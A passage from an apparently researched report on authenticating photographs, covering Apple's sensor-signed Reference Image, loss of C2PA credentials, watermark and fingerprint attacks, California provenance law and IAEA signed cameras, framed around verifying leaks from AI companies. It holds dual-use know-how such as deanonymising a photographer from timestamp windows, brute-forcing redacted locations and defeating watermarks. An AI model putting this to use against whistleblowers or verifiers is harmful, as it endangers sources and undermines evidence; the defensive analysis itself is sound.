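2. The sensor captures the picture and immediately signs the pixel data and its own metadata.
3. The Secure Enclave signs the few values that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom.
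4. The phone adds evidence of the time and saves everything as a raw file in the common DNG format, which Apple calls a secure digital negative.

An attacker with Buchanan's level of control over an iPhone could still delete a negative, but could not replace its pixels without invalidating the sensor's signature. The zoom and exposure settings may be easier to falsify because they come from software outside the sensor, as Gregory notes. Apple says, correctly, that this metadata cannot alter the pixels, but a false zoom boundary could presumably still crop something important out of the finished picture.

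### Developing the negative on Apple's servers

The signed data needs processing before it can be viewed as a photograph. Each pixel of a colour sensor normally records only one colour, so software has to estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. If the phone's ordinary software did this, a compromised operating system could change the picture. Apple therefore does it in Private Cloud Compute, its cloud service designed to prevent even Apple from seeing the data being processed.

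When the owner chooses to develop a negative, the phone uploads it. The servers check the signatures of the sensor and the Secure Enclave, confirm that the two belong together, and check the timestamps. A neural network then estimates whether the data has the physical characteristics of data from a real Apple sensor. If the negative passes these checks, the servers demosaic it, correct for the lens, adjust the tones and compress the result into a JPEG. Apple's signing service adds the final signature, which is the same for every photographer.

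Outsiders need some assurance that the servers do nothing else to the picture. According to Faq-mac's *Entender la nueva "Imagen de referencia" de Apple* (2026), a Spanish translation of Apple's paper, Apple records every production version of the server software in a public log, which it can add to but not rewrite. Experts can inspect the programs, and a phone sends its data only to a server that can prove it is running a version from the log. These checks are much better than a promise from Apple, but in practice a newspaper or inspectorate would rely on the few people able to inspect the programs.

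The neural network is harder to judge, because Apple keeps its workings private. Gregory finds this defensible, since publishing them would help forgers. Besides scoring each picture, Apple keeps a running score for each sensor, which can reveal anomalies too small to notice in one picture. Suppose genuine pictures score 0.90 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a forger's pictures average 0.87 (the numbers are invented). A single score of 0.87 is unremarkable. But the average of 25 independent scores has a standard deviation of only

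$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{25}} = 0.01$$

so a running average of 0.87 would be three standard deviations too low. The running score is therefore a good defence against someone who forges pictures regularly. Someone who wants to frame an AI company may need only one.

Reference images look duller than ordinary iPhone photographs because the servers do only basic processing. The simpler processing is an advantage when photographing a control-room monitor, because Apple's description of it doesn't include merging exposures, which could distort numbers in a Pixel photograph.

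*«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that the final signature combines two schemes, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that C2PA allows, but ML-DSA is designed to withstand one. This could matter in a treaty dispute if one side questions a photograph decades after it was taken.

Anyone with an iPhone, iPad or Mac running Apple's 2026 operating systems can view a reference image. The viewer's device checks locally whether the picture is still valid, without telling Apple which picture it is, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came*, which describes an August test version of iOS 27. The local check avoids the privacy problem of C2PA's online revocation check.

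### When the sensor captured the picture, and where

An ordinary trusted timestamp shows that a picture existed by a certain time, but not that it is recent. Apple adds evidence from before the capture. While the phone has a connection, it regularly requests a signed time token from Apple's timestamp service, on average every 15 minutes worldwide, and keeps the latest one. In Gregory's account, the sensor signs this lower time bound together with the raw data. In outline, if $T_1$ is the token and $H$ a hash function, the sensor computes

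$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{sensor}}\big(H(\text{pixels} \,\|\, T_1)\big)$$

Nobody could have had $T_1$ before the service issued it, so the sensor must have made the signature $\sigma$ after that. The phone then requests another token, $T_2$, which presumably covers $\sigma$ and so shows that it already existed. If the two tokens give the times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the capture time $t$ satisfies

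$$t_1 \le t \le t_2$$

Suppose an employee's phone gets a token at 08:52, loses its connection inside the building, and gets the next token at 18:10. The employee takes a photograph at 14:30. The proof shows only that the photograph was taken at some point between 08:52 and 18:10, a window of 9 hours 18 minutes. If the phone had stayed connected, the window would probably have been about 15 minutes. A Pixel 10 could have given a more exact time from its own clock, whereas Apple's two times come from a server.

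The lower bound could settle a dispute that an ordinary timestamp could not. If an agreement took effect on 1 June and the company said the photograph dated from April, a first token from 3 June would show that the sensor captured it after the agreement took effect. But a wide window is easy to misread, because somebody who keeps a phone offline from March to June gets a window that includes March even if they take the picture in June. Keeping the phone offline widens the window, which still includes the true capture time.

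If the first token fails verification, Apple's servers use 31 March 2026 instead, because the feature did not exist before then. If the later token is missing or invalid, they use the time they develop the picture.

The window can also help a company identify the photographer. If the building blocks radio signals, the employee probably went in a few minutes after 08:52 and came out a few minutes before 18:10. The company could search its door records for people who arrived between 08:52 and about 09:10 and left shortly before 18:10. An employee can make this harder by turning off the phone's connections at 22:00 the evening before and restoring them at 07:00 the morning after. The window then lasts 33 hours and covers everyone who worked that day, but it also proves less about when the photo was taken.

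The timestamp service should receive little information about the phone's location. Rechsteiner reports that the phone sends its encrypted requests through Oblivious HTTP, which uses a relay to hide the phone's internet address from the service.

Apple lists the contents of the negative as the pixels, the essential sensor metadata and the time bounds, and does not include location. Gregory confirms that the system does not rely on location for verification, and sees this as an advantage because location data can be inaccurate and intrusive. A reference image therefore cannot show by itself which building a control room is in. The ordinary photograph saved with it may still contain a GPS position if the owner lets the camera record one, so an employee should check before sending both.

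### What an undeveloped negative can do

Engadget reports that the owner can keep an undeveloped negative indefinitely or pass it to someone else to develop. A monitoring body could therefore receive the negative over an encrypted channel and develop it itself, so the employee would not have to upload anything to Private Cloud Compute.

But the negative contains more than the finished picture. 9to5Mac reports that, according to the privacy text in the test version, transfers of undeveloped photographs may include unique hardware identifiers and any uncropped footage. An employee who zooms in on a monitor may therefore send a wider view of the room that includes the desk and the wall behind, which investigators would probably welcome. That view may also show a colleague's face or the photographer's reflection.

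The monitoring body could use the hardware identifiers to tell that ten negatives came from one phone, which it could not do with ten Pixel photographs. The employee could also prove authorship later by taking a new reference photograph with the same phone and letting the body compare the identifiers. A company that obtained a negative could make the same comparison with a phone it had seized. The body should therefore keep the negative secret and publish, at most, the reference image, which has no public identifier linking it to other pictures from the phone.

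After development, the phone moves the negative to its folder of deleted photographs and erases it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it. An employee has to recover the negative within that time to keep it, or erase it sooner if they fear a search.

Waiting too long to develop a negative is also risky, because the monitoring body depends on Apple's servers to develop it, and Apple could close the service or stop accepting pictures from that sensor. Developing the negative early avoids this risk but creates a record at Apple.

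### Revocation and Apple's private record

Apple can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor, according to passages from its paper quoted in Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026). Nikon could do neither in 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) reports, based on the test version, that Apple can also refuse to authenticate further pictures from a suspect sensor.

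Each developed picture gets a unique ID, and Apple keeps a private record linking sensors to images, which lets it revoke all the pictures from one sensor. Engadget reports that the service holding this record has no access to the images. According to MacRumors, Apple receives sensor data, a hash and the results of the checks, but not the raw photograph.

A court order could probably still be used to identify a witness from the record. If a government that wants to protect the company gives Apple a leaked reference image, Apple could use the ID or the hash to find the sensor. The factory record links the sensor to one phone, and Apple or a shop presumably knows who bought or activated that phone. The record could also identify other reference images from the same sensor, and anyone who had those images could search them for clues. Sending the negative to a monitoring body would not prevent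 any of this, because the body would upload the same sensor's signature when it developed the negative. If nobody develops the negative, the record should contain no entry for that picture.

Revocation could also make pictures linkable. If Apple revoked a dozen images at the same moment, an observer might guess that they came from one sensor. This would not break Apple's promise that it can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer's identity.

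Apple can revoke all the forgeries from one phone, which Google would struggle to do, but only because Apple keeps a record that a court could demand. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a photojournalist working in a country with no power over Apple. If Google follows its policy against logging, its approach looks safer for an AI company's employee whose government wants to know who leaked a photograph.

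### Objections and replies

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit challenged what the system proves, objecting, among other things, that someone could photograph a screen. Signing in the sensor does not protect against this, and the resulting data should have the physical characteristics that Apple's neural network expects. The time window would also be genuine, even if the picture on the screen were years old.

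Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, notes that the paper doesn't specify whether the fraud analysis looks for recapture, as capture apps have done for some time. Apple may check for recapture without saying so, but a monitoring body shouldn't count on that until Apple publishes test results. The raw negative could help an analyst detect recapture, because the phone's usual processing hasn't smoothed away faint traces of a screen.

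One reply is that the system was never meant to judge the scene. Rechsteiner says that a reference image proves where the picture came from, not that its subject is genuine. Apple is less careful about this distinction, beginning its paper with photographs meant to prove that something really happened, which no camera signature can do. Gregory considers the approach the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. He is probably right about the path from the sensor to the finished file, but "reality" is too strong because a forger can photograph a screen.

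Outside researchers have also had little time to look for flaws. The phones went on sale on 18 September 2026, and the weaknesses in Canon's system became public only years after Canon introduced it.

Dependence on Apple is a more serious objection for an international body. Apple certifies the sensor keys, runs the timestamp service and the servers, makes the final signature and decides what to revoke. Outsiders can use the public log to help check the server software, but not to confirm that the factory certified only keys from real sensors. A government that could force Apple to certify one false key might be able to sign any data that passed the neural network. Apple also develops AI models, so it could one day be under investigation itself.

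The Pixel 10 depends on Google in much the same way. A witness who can do so safely could photograph the same monitor with phones from both companies. A forger would then have to defeat two different systems to fake the pair, although recapture would still work against both.

Checking is less convenient because Apple's system is separate from C2PA. People need a recent Apple device to view reference images, and a newsroom that relies on C2PA validators needs a separate procedure for these images. Apple provides programming interfaces that let other developers' apps display them, but so far only on its own operating systems. Gregory mentions a promise of third-party viewers. An inspectorate can easily afford a Mac, so the expense would be a greater burden for members of the public who want to check a disputed photograph for themselves.

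Availability may limit the system more than any of this. According to Apple, Reference Image was not available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, so an agreement that covered China could not rely on it. In the European Union, people could develop and view reference images but not capture them with the new phones. A monitoring body in Brussels could develop a negative from an employee in California, but an employee of a European AI company could not have made one in the EU.

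### Two research designs

Like Apple, researchers at ETH Zurich have moved the signature to the sensor, developing a chip that cryptographically signs images as it captures them, according to dcod.ch's *Apple Reference Image certifie les photos de l'iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). A complete camera would also need a trustworthy way to develop the signed data, which Apple's servers provide for the iPhone.

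*Signing Right Away* keeps development inside the device. Its author, Yejun Jang, proposes an architecture and a plan for building it, informed by prototyping. The sensor and the main processor first prove their identities to each other, so an HDMI adapter posing as a sensor would fail. They then encrypt the data on the connection between them. The sensor also numbers each frame and computes an authentication code with a key $K$ that it shares with the processor:

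$$c_n = \mathrm{MAC}_K(n \,\|\, \text{frame}_n)$$

The processor computes the same code and compares the two. A mismatch means somebody has changed the frame, while a repeated or out-of-order number $n$ means somebody may be replaying an old one. Jang found during development that the MIPI Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for connections inside devices, had independently standardised similar protections, mainly for cars, where a driver-assistance system must also check that its pictures come from a real camera. But the MIPI standard protects the data only as far as the processor, so someone who later receives the picture has no proof of how it got there.

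Jang's design provides that proof by developing and signing the picture in the processor's trusted execution environment. The C2PA manifest could also record which encryption the device used and a frame number, along with the evidence about the sensor.

As with Canon's old system, anyone who can check the authentication code can also make one. An outsider therefore can't check the sensor's code directly and has to rely on what the processor signed about it. Apple's sensor uses a public-key signature, which the cloud servers can check without trusting the phone's processor. An attacker who broke into the trusted execution environment of a phone built to Jang's design could alter a picture after the check and still get a valid signature. On an iPhone, the altered data would no longer match the sensor's signature.

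With Jang's design, a witness in a building without a connection can produce a finished, signed picture, and anyone with a C2PA validator can check its signature without Apple's servers or an Apple device. But each phone signs with its own key, so a company could link a leaked photograph to other pictures from the same phone. One-time certificates like Google's could probably fix this without changing how the sensor and processor authenticate each other.

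## How credentials are stripped, lost or contradicted after capture

A signature on a photograph is useful only while the two stay together. A Pixel 10 signs a picture before its owner sends it to anyone. The file then passes through software designed to keep pictures small and easy to open, and much of that software discards the manifest, which contains the signature, as a side effect.

### One photograph in five kinds of software

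A photograph signed by a Pixel 10 often loses its manifest when someone sends it through a messaging app. Most such apps shrink photographs by decoding the JPEG into pixels, reducing the number of pixels and encoding a new JPEG. The manifest is stored in labelled segments ahead of the image data, and an encoder that doesn't recognise those segments usually leaves them out, so the recipient's validator has nothing to check. If the app did copy them across, the validator would report a mismatch between the manifest and the new image data. End-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this, since the app shrinks the picture before encrypting it. Many apps can also send a picture as a document, which normally leaves the file unchanged and so preserves the manifest.

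The friend posts the picture on a social platform, which compresses it again and usually makes copies in several sizes. A platform could sign each copy with a new manifest that lists the upload as an ingredient. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends that platforms explore this.

A screenshot of a signed photo doesn't include the photo's manifest, because the phone makes a new picture from only what is on the screen. Most of the detail is also lost. If the original measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and the phone's screen is 1,080 pixels wide, the screenshot shows the photo at 1,080 by 810, which is about 7% of the original pixels.

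Converting a file to another format breaks the hard binding even if the picture looks the same, as Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. Converting a JPEG to PNG can leave every decoded pixel unchanged, but the PNG file contains different bytes, so its hash is different.

A newspaper's picture desk has the best chance of keeping the credential. Adobe Photoshop supports C2PA, and Camera Bits has announced support in Photo Mechanic, a program for press photographers. If the desk crops the original in a program that supports the standard, with the feature switched on, the exported file keeps the camera's manifest and gains a new one. But every program that handles the picture has to preserve the credential, including the one that resizes pictures for the website. The edit history may also be incomplete. *Media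 Integrity and Authentication* warns that someone can paste AI-generated pixels into a picture without the manifest recording their source.

### What platforms did in tests

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether credentials survive an upload. The newspaper generated a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credentials, including YouTube, whose owner, Google, sits on C2PA's steering committee. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the clip's origin, and viewers had to open the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content".

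The test used an AI-generated video, so it isn't direct evidence about camera photographs. But cameras attach the same kind of record, so a platform that discards OpenAI's manifest would probably discard a camera's too.

Newer tests mostly measure labelling. The publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. In an earlier audit of the same platforms, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts.

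Part of the problem is that platforms read different kinds of metadata. IPTC, discussing Indicator's March 2026 study, notes that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI, which uses a different metadata field, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

A label is also much less useful to an investigator than a manifest. A platform can read the manifest during the upload, display a label and discard the manifest, leaving viewers with nothing to check. *Media Integrity and Authentication* shows how the same signed AI image, made in February 2026, appeared on several platforms. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed a credential automatically. In the study's examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the person posting the image had chosen to add the label.

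### Removing metadata on purpose

Newsrooms that receive leaks have good reason to clean files, because a photograph's ordinary metadata can include a location, time and phone model that help an employer find the source. Cleaning programs often write a new file containing only the picture, which also removes the manifest. A leak-submission system that did this automatically on arrival would destroy what may be the newsroom's only signed copy. It would be better to encrypt and keep the original, and clean only the copies that leave the archive.

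An editor can sometimes delete selected metadata without invalidating the signature. For example, a Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS position out of its hash, so an editor can remove the position and the signature remains valid.

C2PA's redaction feature lets an editor delete an assertion from the camera's manifest. The camera's claim still contains the deleted assertion's hash, so the camera's signature remains valid. A validator accepts the missing assertion because the editor's new claim lists the deletion.

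The remaining hash can give away what the editor deleted if there are few possibilities. Suppose the assertion contained a position to the nearest metre, everything else in it is predictable, and an investigator knows that the photographer was somewhere in a city measuring 10 km by 10 km. There are then

$$10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 10^8$$

positions to try. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so it would find the right one almost at once. Random data that the device added to the assertion before hashing it would prevent this, provided the editor deleted the random data too.

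### Finding a lost manifest again

A watermark or fingerprint, known as a soft binding, can lead back to a lost manifest only if someone has already put a copy of the manifest in a repository and linked the binding to it.

Software adds a watermark by changing the pixels slightly so that they encode an identification number. A decoder later reads the number from a copy of the picture and looks it up in the repository. The device has to add the watermark before it computes the hard binding, because changing the pixels afterwards would invalidate the binding.

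A fingerprint is a short number that software computes from a picture's rough appearance, without changing the picture. The software then searches the repository for the same number or a similar one. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others. The resulting 64 bits usually change little when someone recompresses the picture.

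Watermarks can survive some common edits. Nemecek and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a tool from Meta, to put a 256-bit watermark into 500 AI-generated images. They then recompressed the images, cropped them, or simulated a screenshot by shrinking, recompressing and enlarging them. A decoder correctly recovered at least 90.2% of the bits from every image, above the 75% they required to count the watermark as present.

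Accidental detections should be extremely rare. In images without a watermark, the decoder got 50.2% of the bits right on average, about the same as tossing a coin. If the bits behave like independent coin tosses, the average is 128 correct bits out of 256. The threshold of 192 is

$$\frac{192 - 128}{\sqrt{256 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = 8$$

standard deviations higher, which a random picture would reach with a probability of about 2 in $10^{16}$. A search through a billion stored watermarks would still produce a false match only about once in four million attempts.

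Deliberate attacks are a much bigger problem. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2024 competition whose winning entry used generative AI to remove several kinds of watermark with little visible damage. An attacker can also copy a watermark from one picture into another. *Media Integrity and Authentication* calls this difficult but possible, and notes that the decoder would then find a genuine number that belongs to the wrong picture.

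Fingerprints are easier to confuse. An attacker can alter a picture so that its fingerprint matches that of a completely different picture. A small edit that changes what a picture means may also leave its fingerprint unchanged. In the 8-by-8 example, each square of a 4,000-by-3,000 photograph averages 187,500 pixels. If a number on a monitor covers 4,000 pixels, it makes up about 2% of one square, so changing it would probably not change the fingerprint. A search using the altered copy would then still find the employee's manifest.

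After finding a manifest, a validator can compare its hard binding with the file. This check reliably rejects a manifest that belongs to a different picture, but it also rejects the correct manifest if a platform has recompressed the picture. A person then has to compare the copy with the original or with a thumbnail in the manifest, and the thumbnail may be too small to show a disputed detail, such as a number.

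A leaked photograph's manifest won't be in a public repository unless somebody put it there. The monitoring body could run a private repository instead. When an employee sent it an original, it could store the manifest with a fingerprint of the photograph, then use the fingerprint to recognise altered copies that appeared online.

### Which results justify high confidence

*Media Integrity and Authentication* examines 60 combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks. It assumes that a company such as Microsoft has made and signed a picture in a secure data centre and registered its manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 of the combinations justify high confidence that the file is the one the company signed.

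In 16 of those, the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches, and the watermark and fingerprint checks make no difference. In the remaining four, the file's own manifest is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches. A fingerprint match is never enough. According to the study, fingerprints are useful for forensic work, where a person reviews each match, but unsuitable for a public checking tool.

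The study therefore recommends combining manifests with watermarks, which is sensible but of limited help with shared photographs. Relying on the watermark gives high confidence only if the rest of the file is unchanged since signing, as when someone has deleted the manifest and touched nothing else. After a screenshot or a platform's recompression, the study classes the result as low confidence.

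According to the study, a conventional camera working offline cannot provide high-confidence results, and signing requires secure hardware in the device. Even the Pixel's secure hardware did not prevent Buchanan's forgeries. The study also predicts that the most capable attackers, such as governments, will be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

When no provenance data is left, an investigator can use a program that estimates whether AI made the picture. The study speculates that Microsoft's detectors might be correct about 95% of the time on pictures from known generators when nobody is trying to fool the detectors. It cites research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult test pictures. It also points out that people will trust the best detectors most, which makes their remaining mistakes more harmful.

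### Making a real photograph look false

An attacker can also use working provenance tools to discredit a genuine photograph, without forging anything. *Media Integrity and Authentication* calls this a reversal attack. Suppose the company copies the employee's picture after it appears online, opens it in an AI editor and removes a speck of dust. The editor signs the result and correctly records that AI modified part of it. The company circulates this version, and a checking tool that reduces the record to a short label describes it as AI-modified or AI-generated.

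The study recommends that checking tools show where the edit occurred and a thumbnail of the picture before it. A viewer could then see that AI had changed only a speck of dust. This would work well if people looked at those details, but many will see only the label or a screenshot of it.

*AB 2713* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, describes a second version that requires no visible change. Someone feeds a real picture into an AI system, which returns it unaltered except for a watermark that identifies it as AI output. The company could instead generate a similar picture, show that a detector correctly identifies it as synthetic, and suggest that the employee's picture came from the same source.

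The best defence is the original file with an early trusted timestamp. If the camera's manifest predates the AI version, the company will struggle to argue that the photograph came from an AI editor. *Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests that photographers could eventually store their manifests in a distributed database for this purpose. An employee who had already sent the original to the monitoring body would have this protection without publishing anything.

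### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

In their main experiment, Nemecek and colleagues signed each of their 500 watermarked AI images twice, with two different manifests. The honest manifest recorded that a generative model had created the image. The misleading one listed only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the image's source. Both signatures were valid, and the watermark in the pixels still identified the image as AI-generated.

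The researchers uploaded one of these images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool. The tool labelled it as AI-generated when it carried the accurate manifest, but as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The only warning was about the researchers' home-made certificate, and it would not have appeared with a certificate from a recognised authority.

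The paper says that C2PA permits a manifest to leave out any mention of AI. That may be slightly overstated, because C2PA's rules for implementers require a program to state whether it created a file or opened an existing one. But a forger could comply by truthfully recording that the program opened an existing file, and still not mention AI.

Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both signals and flagging any file where they conflict. Their method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with misleading manifests. But the test was easy, because the researchers wrote both manifests themselves and used one very durable watermark, so the program had to make only a few simple comparisons. They did not test any signed camera photographs.

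Their proposal is still an easy precaution, and some companies have started to read both signals. OpenAI offers a tool that checks for Content Credentials and for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. At launch, it covered only content from OpenAI's own systems. If the tool finds neither signal, it doesn't rule out OpenAI's involvement, because someone may have removed the signals.

An AI watermark would be especially revealing in a file with an intact camera manifest. Adding a watermark changes the pixels, so an opponent who planted one after the camera signed the file would break the hard binding. Unless the detector is wrong, the watermark was already there at signing, perhaps because someone injected an AI image into the camera or because the phone's own AI tools added it. The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence in the employee's favour, since a forger can use a generator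 that doesn't add one.

### What the law requires

California has passed the most direct legal duty to preserve provenance data. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), known as AB 853, amended the state's AI Transparency Act and set these dates:

| Start date | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio |
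| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect and display provenance data, and not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites offering AI models for download | Not knowingly offer systems that omit the disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Embed a hidden disclosure by default and give users the option |

Platforms count as large if they had more than two million unique monthly users in the past year. The definition covers social media, file sharing, search engines and messaging services that can send content to more than 100 people at once. A popular messaging app with large groups therefore seems to qualify. Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a separate violation.

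The ban on stripping applies only "to the extent technically feasible". It covers digital signatures and provenance data that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, provided they follow a widely adopted standard. It does not expressly forbid recompression. A platform might therefore keep the manifest but recompress the picture, and a validator would then report a mismatch to viewers.

AB 853's rule for cameras applies to devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California from 2028, so older models are exempt. SFist's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes the rule as covering devices manufactured in California, which is much narrower. The disclosure must give the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The law doesn't require the camera to sign any of this, and most cameras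 already write similar details into metadata that anyone can edit. *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that the law may lead platforms to display such insecure data, which would be worse than displaying nothing if viewers trusted it.

California's governor approved AB 2713, which amends the act's section on platforms, on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2713* (2026). According to the California Assembly's summary in *AB 2713* (2026), the April version would let platforms offer the provenance data as a separate download, in a format that people could not easily attach to unrelated content. It would also extend the ban on stripping to content that users download. A second law, SB 1000, took effect the same day and extended the duties of AI providers to systems with fewer than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI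 Transparency Requirements* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form. This duty applies to synthetic content, so it would not put a signature on a photograph taken with a camera. China's rules on synthetic media go further in one respect by forbidding both individuals and companies from removing or hiding the required labels on AI content.

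### Handing over the original file

The employee can avoid most of these losses by giving the original file to the monitoring body before posting, editing or forwarding it as an ordinary picture. The employee can send it in an encrypted archive, which restores the same bytes when decrypted, on a memory card, or through a messaging app that sends the file as a document. Sending the file's hash separately lets the body confirm that the file arrived unchanged.

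The body should validate the file immediately, save the full validation report, and work only on copies. If it later publishes a cleaned copy to protect the employee, readers will have no signature to check and must rely on the body's account of the original. The company has reason to distrust that account, so the body could have an independent examiner accepted by both sides validate the original and compare it with the published copy.

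## Signed cameras used by nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

Weapons inspectors record inside guarded sites with the host's consent, using equipment that both sides have accepted beforehand. This can settle much of the question of whether a recording is genuine before it is made, whereas a body that publishes a leaked photograph has to persuade the accused company afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps cameras running around the clock in nuclear facilities across the world.

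The IAEA needs a state's agreement to use surveillance. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) explains that the IAEA's agreement with Euratom and European states allows surveillance in its inspections. The IAEA may also seal containers if the parties have agreed to this in more detailed arrangements.

### How the IAEA protects its cameras

After counting the fuel in a storage hall, inspectors need to know whether anyone moves it once they leave. Cameras and seals provide what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. They also save inspectors from watching long operations in person, such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks.

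The IAEA relied for years on 8-mm film cameras. Gartner and Dawes, in *The modular integrated video system (MIVS)*, describe replacing them with video in some 290 facilities, when manufacturers had almost stopped making the film. Digital cameras followed in the 1990s. The current design is the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), built around a camera module called the DCM-C5. The IAEA had almost finished switching to it by mid-2025, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

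The published camera counts are older. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* lists 1,250 cameras at 250 facilities in 33 countries, with about 420 connected to headquarters. In a 2016 article, the IAEA counted more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals.

An NGSS camera signs each picture close to the image sensor, inside a sealed housing. The IAEA encloses the sensor, the signing electronics and the keys in one protected unit, whereas Apple puts the key in the sensor chip.

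The housing has passive protection, which leaves traces such as a broken seal for an inspector to find later, and active protection, which uses power to detect an intrusion as it happens. Optical fibres run through the walls of the DCM-C5, for example, so anyone who drills into it risks breaking one. According to the IAEA, an active mechanism guards the sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic secrets. It presumably erases the secrets if someone opens the unit, as similar devices do.

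The IAEA also says the camera has three layers of cryptographic protection, but doesn't name them. They must include signatures, as well as encryption to stop outsiders from viewing the pictures. The camera can send its data to the IAEA in real time or store it until an inspector arrives.

A signature on an old picture remains valid, so a host could try to replay last week's pictures of a full storage hall while emptying it. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) therefore lists three things monitors need to know about their data: that it came from the specified equipment, that the equipment recorded it in the right period, and that nobody has changed it since. A camera can meet the second requirement by signing the time and a running number along with each picture.

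### Who holds the keys

Some monitoring equipment has used shared keys, which gave it the same weakness as Canon's old cameras. In the first generation of the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array, an American system of electronic seals, staff loaded a secret key into each device by hand and entered the same key into the system that managed the data. Anyone who copied the key from the device or the data system could forge messages from that device.

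A key pair removes the need for a shared secret. The IAEA has begun replacing its main electronic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which appears from its name to use key pairs, since "asymmetric" is the technical term for cryptography based on them. By mid-2025 the new seal was in use at eight facilities in four states.

Public keys also suit "joint-use" equipment, which the IAEA and a state or regional authority both use, because each can check the pictures without sharing a secret key.

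### Gaps in the record

A camera can fail without anyone tampering with it, so the IAEA has to limit gaps in the recordings and judge whether the remaining ones matter. Each NGSS camera has its own recording unit, which collects pictures and status reports from the camera, keeps a copy on a memory card and sends the data to a larger store. The camera has long-lasting batteries, and the recording unit has backup power. An electronic seal can also trigger a picture, for instance when someone opens the seal.

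A gap in the pictures matters if it is long enough for someone to remove the material. Suppose moving a fuel cask out of a hall takes at least 40 minutes and the camera takes a picture every 10 minutes. Any removal then appears in at least four pictures. If the camera misses 20 minutes, a removal will still show up before or after the gap. If it misses two hours, the pictures can't rule out a removal, and inspectors have to rely on a second camera or an unbroken seal, or measure the material again.

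The IAEA reports that its digital surveillance systems, electronic seals and other field systems exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. It defines availability as

$$1 - \frac{\text{system failures}}{\text{total number of system uses}}$$

so the figure means fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses. It does not show how long each failure lasted. If two cameras watch the same hall and each fails once in 1,000 uses, independent failures would leave the hall unwatched once in a million. A fire or power cut could stop both at once, so the real risk is higher. Even so, a record this reliable gave the IAEA some continuity of knowledge in Ukraine when the war restricted its inspectors' access.

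Radiation can also interfere with digital cameras. In 2000 the IAEA installed an earlier digital model in places with strong neutron radiation and found that particles could disrupt its electronics by changing stored bits. In hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material, the IAEA may have to use analogue cameras, whose video signal can't be digitally signed. Rocchi, of the IAEA, describes an alternative that the agency began testing in 2013, a chip that detects changes in the camera's wiring. The chip could reveal that someone had spliced in another video source, but it would not give the inspector a signature to check later.

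Inspectors still have to review the images, because a valid signature doesn't show whether a cask has moved. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning software for this review at seven facilities in Canada, and reports that it saves inspectors a lot of time.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

The host has its own reasons to distrust a camera. It could record a secret design in the background or contain a hidden transmitter. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, gives the two terms that arms control specialists use. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that sensitive information stays secure. Authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the results reflect the true state of the inspected object. (The IAEA uses "authentication" more narrowly, for checks on the data.)

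The two aims conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the device. If the inspectors have it last, they could add a transmitter. If the host has it last, it could alter the device to hide a violation. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Measurement Systems* (2012), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposes a procedure that avoids this:

1. The two sides develop the device together.
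2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use and at least one other to take home.
4. They examine the hardware of the copies they took home.
5. Both sides test the chosen device together.
6. They use it during the visit, and keep any remaining copies as spares under a joint seal.

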